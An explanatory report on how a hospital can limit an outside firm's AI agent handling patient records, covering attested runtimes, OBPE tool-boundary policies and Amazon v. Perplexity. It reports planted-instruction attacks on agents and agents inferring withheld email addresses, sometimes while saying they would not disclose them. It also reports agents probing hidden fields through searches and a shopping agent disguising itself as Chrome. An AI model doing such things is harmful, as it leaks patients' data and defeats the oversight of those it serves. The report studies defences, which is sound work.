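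Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack, with malicious instructions planted in the agent's context. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of cases without a policy and in none with one, although for one kind of attack this depends on the user refusing a request for confirmation. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the time a model request takes.

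The agent did not always recover after a blocked attack. With the largest model tested, it made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of ordinary requests. Malicious text in the context reduced this to 71 per cent, and turning the policy on raised it only to 81 per cent. For the smallest model, the figures were 76, 18 and 27 per cent.

Omega blocked every attack in the tests, although the researchers knew which attack each policy had to stop, and the tools were mock-ups. The result shows that Omega blocks what a policy forbids, but a hospital would have to identify the dangerous calls in advance. The prototype also ran without the separation by privilege level or the secure start-up procedure. The researchers' estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time is reasonable, but the tests provide no evidence that the separation would hold against a malicious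 agent.

Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, so it doesn't cover the inexpensive attacks on server memory published in 2025. It also excludes side-channel attacks, such as those that exploit timing, and attacks that only stop the service. Once Omega has verified a component, Bodea and colleagues assume that the component behaves as its measurement indicates.

### Agent runtimes compared with DRM players

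An attested runtime does much the same job as a DRM player, since both hold a provider's data on a machine that someone else runs. The table compares a player in a customer's home with a runtime that the auditing firm operates on a rented server.

| | DRM player at home | Agent runtime on a rented server | Which is better for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the hardware | The customer | A cloud company | Agent runtime |
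| Recipients | Often millions of strangers | A few firms under contract | Agent runtime |
| What happens to the data | The player shows them | The agent reads, combines and rewrites them | DRM player |
| Recognising a leaked copy | Usually easy | Hard if the agent has reworded it | DRM player |
| What a hash of the software predicts | How the player applies its rules | How the fixed checks work, but not what the model writes | DRM player |

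The hospital's main advantage over a film studio is that the firm rents the server and so does not possess the chip. The hospital has to trust the cloud company instead. With Nitro Enclaves, for example, Amazon itself measures the program and guards the signing keys.

The advantage disappears if the firm owns its servers or the agent runs on a customer's own device. *AgenTEE* (2026) describes a system that uses protected areas of an Arm processor to hide another company's agent code and models from the device's operating system. The system slows the agent by less than 5.15 per cent. As in DRM, the device's owner has both the hardware and a possible reason to attack it.

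A player can keep a film inside protected hardware until it reaches the screen, but an agent passes what it reads to a model, a memory store and tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this technology, points out that protecting one of these components does not protect the others. A hospital that checks only the machine running the model may overlook the database where the agent keeps its notes.

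An agent's leaks are also harder to recognise than copies of a film, because an agent can paraphrase. A note that a patient "has to watch her blood sugar" reveals her diabetes without using any words from her record. Omega's policies can search a message for forbidden words, but this would miss the note about blood sugar. A second model could check the meaning, but it would make mistakes, as Llama Guard did. Restricting where the agent may send text is more reliable than trying to recognise every way of phrasing a secret.

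A provider can learn much more from the hash of a player than from the hash of a model. Given the same licence, count and time, an unaltered player always refuses the sixth play. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, so proof of an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, two models never resisted an attack with hidden instructions, while another resisted it 93 per cent of the time. All were the approved models, so an identity check would have succeeded every time.

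A hash is much more useful for the fixed code around a model. If the supervising program allows only one call to the mail service, it blocks a second call whatever the model writes. *Who Governs the Machine?* therefore argues that attestation for agents should cover the tools and data an agent may use, as well as the hardware. The hospital could ask the firm to attest the supervising program and the policy while letting it keep its prompts private, as Jin and colleagues do. This would partly answer the firm's objection that full logs would reveal its methods.

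Someone still has to inspect that program. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it. A DRM supplier knows its own player, but the hospital would receive a hash of other people's software, and the hash would change with every update. Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on the open-source community's judgement. A group of hospitals could instead pay an inspector to publish a list of approved versions, but they would then have to trust the inspector.

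An attested runtime on a rented server gives the hospital better protection against physical tampering than a studio has in a customer's living room, but less protection against misuse by the approved software.

### The hospital's three conditions in an attested runtime

Suppose the firm rents a server in a guarded data centre, runs a finished version of a system like Omega and lets the hospital write the policy. The hospital's conditions were that the agent use the record for only one task, send one report and then delete the record.

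The runtime cannot verify the agent's purpose, but it can make other purposes hard to pursue. The policy could give the agent one record and a copy of the clinical guideline, and block all output except a report to the hospital. The model might still estimate what the patient would cost an insurer, but the firm would have no permitted way to receive that estimate. Each additional tool weakens this protection. For example, if the agent looks up the guideline on an outside website, its search terms may reveal the diagnosis.

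The limit of one report is easier to enforce, because the supervising program counts the calls in memory that the firm cannot read or change. Preventing a rollback of that count after a restart would also require a trusted counter like the one Omega uses for its long-term store.

Otsuka and colleagues note that models are easy to copy and that only a link to particular hardware can make one instance unique. The hospital can encrypt the record for a key that only one running copy of the runtime holds, to stop the firm from using several copies, each with a fresh count. If that copy crashes before it reports, the hospital must decide whether to resend the record.

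Deletion improves the most, because the hospital can check in advance that the runtime keeps the record only in protected memory and clears it when the task ends, instead of relying on the firm's statement alone. Omega already keeps an agent's short-term memory in the protected machine.

Omega's long-term memory is less suitable. It is a log, and the interface that Bodea and colleagues describe lets agents add and read entries but has no function for deleting them. The design protects an agent against tampering with its memories, but it would also preserve any part of the patient's record that the agent saved. A modified version could encrypt each patient's entries under a separate key and destroy that key after the audit.

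None of this reaches copies outside the protected machine, such as those in the logs of a company that runs an online model.

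## Keeping data and checks outside the operator's runtime

An attested runtime protects data that the hospital sends to the firm. The hospital can also send less data and run more of the checks on its own servers, where they don't depend on the firm's software. It can release only the fields or answers that a task needs, run the analysis where the records are stored, or check each action at the service that performs it.

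### Sending fewer fields, or only an answer

The firm's agent needs the diagnosis, test results, drugs, doses and dates to judge whether a patient's treatment followed a guideline, but not her address, her insurer or the notes from an unrelated operation ten years earlier. Under the principle of data minimisation in European data protection law, an organisation should process only the personal data that its purpose requires. A field that stays at the hospital cannot end up in the firm's logs or backups.

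Sometimes the hospital can send an answer instead of the data. If the guideline calls for an antibiotic within an hour of arrival, the hospital's own system can compare the arrival and antibiotic times and return "yes" or "no".

This works only for questions the hospital has anticipated. An auditor who notices an unusually low dose may want to know whether the patient has kidney disease, and would then have to request another field. Even without a name, a record may identify someone through a rare diagnosis and an admission date.

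### Running the analysis where the records are

The firm can also send its program to the hospital and receive only the results. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, works roughly like this. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the platform runs them where the real records are, and staff check the results before releasing them.

The check is necessary because a program can hide data in its results. Suppose the firm's program returns a checklist of 20 yes-or-no answers:

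`2^20 = 1,048,576 possible checklists`

The American list of diagnosis codes, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 entries. A malicious program can encode any one of them in 17 yes-or-no answers, since 2^17 is 131,072. To catch this, the hospital would have to inspect the program or compare a sample of the answers with the records. A written report could hide far more data.

An agent also needs a model, and using an online one would send text outside the hospital. The hospital could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers, if it has the hardware and the firm's agent works well with that model.

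Moving the program to the hospital also reverses the trust problem, because the hospital controls the machine and could copy the firm's prompts and methods. The firm may therefore want an attested runtime to protect them.

### Checking actions at the service that performs them

The hospital's own mail service can count the agent's reports, and its other systems can run similar checks on any action that needs them. If the agent is allowed to correct billing codes, the record system can accept a new code but refuse a change to a drug dose. It can also hold an unusual request until a staff member approves it.

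*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) adds two cautions about such approvals. An approval must apply only to the exact request the staff member saw, or the agent could get approval for one change and make another. Staff who face too many requests may also start approving them without reading them.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda built Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system that selects data and checks actions at the tool boundary. It is called "out-of-band" because the checks run outside the agent's reasoning. OBPE addresses the common problem of an agent's credential allowing more than its job requires. For example, an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project may hold a credential that can read many projects, and the server will accept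 requests to read any of them.

With OBPE, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. The boundary learns which agent is calling from the platform that runs it, not from anything the agent writes, and selects the policies for that agent.
2. A connector translates the call into terms the policies use, such as "read these fields of this record".
3. The boundary refuses the call, holds it for an outside decision or permits it.
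4. If it permits the call, it may first narrow the request, for example by adding a condition to a search.
5. The data system carries out the request, using a credential that the agent never sees.
6. The boundary removes forbidden records and fields from the reply, masks sensitive values and passes the rest to the agent.

The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets a ceiling on what any agent may receive or do. A separate agent policy can lower that ceiling for one agent but never raise it. In simplified notation:

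`records returned = records allowed by owner policy AND by agent policy`

`record limit = smallest of (agent's request, owner's cap, agent policy's cap)`

Suppose the hospital's ceiling for auditors is 50 records without names, and the agent policy for the guideline check allows one record, so the agent receives one record without a name. If somebody at the firm rewrites the agent policy to allow 100 records with names, the agent still receives at most 50, without names.

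Millstone and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the agent policy cannot exceed the ceiling and the order of the rules does not matter. Order did matter in Agenra's permission lists because each action used up a permission, whereas the restrictions in OBPE's released prototype do not run out with use. The prototype does not keep the trustworthy history needed to limit the total number of actions, so the hospital would still need its own counter for the one-report rule.

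The proofs also assume that the boundary and the platform that identifies the agent are trustworthy. The hospital can run the boundary itself, but the firm runs the agents and could let one of them use another's identity. The hospital should therefore set the ceiling no higher than what it would let every one of the firm's agents receive.

### The test with Jira and ServiceNow

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software faults and other work, and ServiceNow, which handles support requests. They gave 71 tasks to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents had only basic instructions, some also had six data-handling rules in their prompt, and some had both the rules and the boundary. Including several further comparisons, the experiment had 3,621 trials.

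| Outcome | Basic prompt | Rules in the prompt | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The final answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the task asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
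| The agent did the allowed work without any failure or disclosure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but hardly changed what data they received. The data received matters more to a hospital that does not trust the firm, because the runtime can store it. When a second model reviewed the agents' answers, 58.6 per cent of trials still failed, because the reviewer saw each answer only after the data had reached the agent. That comparison used only Claude Sonnet.

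Many of the tasks were variations on the same scenario. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the boundary reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. In a harder set of 20 tasks, another model played an attacker that rephrased its requests for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with the prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with the boundary.

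Another comparison supports selecting individual fields instead of whole records. With controls on whole records alone, 47 per cent of Claude Sonnet's trials had no failures. Removing fields raised this to 69 per cent, and masking values and blocking forbidden changes raised it to 89 per cent. Searching the remaining text for secrets such as passwords brought it to 100 per cent, though Millstone and colleagues do not claim that such a search would find every secret in other settings.

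The boundary also left more requests unfulfilled, partly because the policy refused or held 12 of the 71 tasks, and none of those counted as done. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. Language models judged the last two outcomes in the table, although a second judge found a similar improvement in safe, useful work.

The evidence is strong for the paths the prototype covers, but it comes from a company that runs a production version of the system. The tests also used no live service. A fault in the mock search system affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding them lowered the reduction only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

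OBPE also needs a description of the fields each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone would have to write that description and keep it up to date.

### Inferring what the boundary removed

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full boundary, the agent's final answer contained an exact email address that the agent had never received. The agent inferred each address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format. In some cases it did so while explaining why it would not disclose the address.

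In another trial, the boundary hid the email field, but the agent could still search by it. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and learned that there were two. Searches for "yara" and "singh" each matched one. The automatic measure recorded no failure, because no protected address appeared in the context or the answer. One of the two model judges counted the result as a disclosure of protected facts.

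Millstone and colleagues compare this with an old problem in statistical databases, where permitted totals reveal a fact about one person. Suppose the hospital refuses to release any count below five. An agent asks how many patients on a ward have diabetes and receives 9. It asks again, excluding anyone born on 3 May 1951, and receives 8. The rule allows both counts. If only one patient on the ward was born that day, the agent knows that this patient has diabetes.

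Possible defences include rounding the counts and limiting how many related questions an agent may ask. The researchers did not test either defence. Refusing every search on a hidden field would also disable useful policies that select records by that field.

The audit can't work without allowing some inferences. An insulin prescription suggests diabetes even if the hospital removes the diagnosis, and an auditor needs to see the prescription to check the dose. Removing a field can also mislead the agent. If the agent treats a shortened record as complete, it may report that a doctor ignored an allergy test when the hospital had withheld the result.

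### Data the firm already holds

A server-side check decides whether the next request succeeds. It cannot make the firm delete an earlier reply, keep that reply out of a training set or use it for only one purpose. The firm may hold everything the hospital has sent, and cancelling the firm's credential only stops it from receiving more.

Even a firm that wants to delete a record may find it difficult. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, explain that vector databases, which agents use for long-term memory, often only mark an entry as deleted. Removing the data requires a resource-intensive clean-up. If the firm has used the record to fine-tune a model, the information may also be in the model's weights, and removing it from there requires complex "machine unlearning".

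Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for arrangements in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. Each organisation gives up sole control of the whole system. The hospital can enforce a rule at its own boundary, but it needs the firm's cooperation, or some way to pressure the firm, to have a rule carried out inside the firm.

### Data spaces

Data spaces are networks in which organisations exchange data under common rules and through compatible software. They try to cover the duties that remain after data is transferred. In the design from the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), each organisation runs a connector, a program for offering and receiving data. The connectors of the two organisations agree on a machine-readable contract before any data moves. The contract may limit the number of uses, specify a purpose or require deletion by a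 certain date.

The recipient's connector is supposed to carry out these duties. If the hospital sends a record that the firm must delete within a week, the firm's connector can start the deletion without waiting for a request, which a check at the hospital cannot do.

However, the firm's connector runs on the firm's computers, so it is another trusted client that the firm could alter. IDSA's design gives the hospital more reason to trust the connector by certifying organisations and connectors, logging transactions in a clearing house and, at the strictest security level, using remote attestation.

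The connector also has to control the program that uses the data. Once the connector passes a record to an ordinary agent runtime, it can delete its own copy but not the text in the agent's context or notes. The runtime would therefore have to be under the connector's control or enforce the same policy itself. Like any other monitor, the connector cannot check the purpose for which data is used.

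### Contracts, audits and marked copies

The hospital can try to detect and penalise breaches of duties it cannot enforce. Its contract with the firm can forbid training on patient records, name the companies that may process them, set a deadline for deleting them and fix the damages for a breach. It can also allow the hospital to inspect the firm's systems. An inspector could check whether backups expire on time and whether the runtime sends text to a company the contract does not name.

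Logs help most when the firm did not write them. The hospital's own log shows which fields it released, to whom and when. A log from the company hosting the model could show how much text the firm sent there. If the firm reports one short audit and the host recorded a thousand long requests, the hospital has reason to ask questions, although the firm may have made the extra requests for other clients.

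Marked copies can help trace a leak to its source. The hospital can give each firm a slightly different version of a document, for example by varying the order of items where the order has no medical meaning. Five such two-way choices can distinguish 2^5 = 32 firms. These marks disappear if an agent paraphrases the text.

A decoy record is harder to lose. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long added invented names with real addresses, so that unauthorised letters reach the list's owner. A hospital that sends a batch of records could similarly include an invented patient and monitor that patient's telephone number. It would have to keep the decoy out of real care and remove it from the audit's statistics. If the hospital sends only one record, it cannot include an invented patient, and falsifying the real record could distort the audit.

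Short-lived credentials limit how much the firm can collect unnoticed. A credential might open one patient's record for one hour, measured by the hospital's clock, which the firm cannot set back. The hospital can also set conditions for each renewal. If the firm audits patients in weekly batches, the hospital can withhold the next batch until the firm provides a signed statement that it has deleted the last one, though that statement may be false.

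In a simple model, a penalty deters a deliberate breach if:

`chance of detection and proof × penalty > gain from the breach`

Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm could sell information from patient records for $50,000 and would owe $1 million if the hospital proved the sale. The firm would expect to lose money on the sale if the chance of detection and proof were above 5 per cent. If the contract capped damages at $100,000, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent for the firm to expect a loss. This calculation leaves out the loss of other clients, which may worry the firm more than the damages, and does not cover carelessness or an employee who acts alone.

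These measures work better with a few identified operators than with millions of anonymous customers. The hospital can inspect twenty firms, negotiate with each and identify the source of a leak from a handful of marks. Each firm also has assets and a reputation to lose. A film studio cannot inspect a million homes, and if it traces a copy to a false name, it has nobody to sue. Suing an ordinary customer may also cost more than the customer can pay.

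### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute about shopping agents shows what happens when a site has no contract with the company behind the agent. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not permit this, and repeated the objection afterwards.

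Amazon's servers had difficulty telling the Assistant from a human customer because the browser ran on the customer's computer and the customer had a valid account. Browsers normally identify themselves with a short user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active agent. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Amazon alleged that Comet falsely presented the activity as coming from Google Chrome. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant. A server-side check of this string depends on the client describing itself truthfully.

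Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she also ordered the company to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. A server-side check could not have forced Perplexity to destroy that data. But the appeals court suspended the injunction before it took effect and vacated it on 4 August.

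In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Judge Smith, 2026), the appeals court concluded that the user, with the Assistant as a tool, "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity did. The court noted that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

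The court limited its decision to the facts before it, leaving open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant enough to count as gaining access. It also left open whether other kinds of claim might succeed, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the appeals court left the ruling in place.

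Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes two moves reported on 21 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and told customers that an unauthorised agent breached the terms they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, but evidently found another way to recognise the agent. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse could use such details from secure storage without seeing them.

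The case against Perplexity is still undecided. A federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (1 December 2026).

Comet's users also depend on Perplexity's software to respect their choices. A proposed class action filed on 27 November alleges that after users switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of the pages they visited. No court has ruled on these claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

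The hospital is in a stronger position than Amazon because it has a contract with the firm itself. Amazon's terms bind its customers, so enforcing them may mean acting against people whose business it wants. But anti-hacking law may help the hospital little if the firm misuses a record the hospital agreed to release. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to obtain information from a computer does not break the federal anti-hacking law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. So the firm's agent could fetch a record it is allowed to obtain, and the firm could use it to price insurance, probably without breaking that law.
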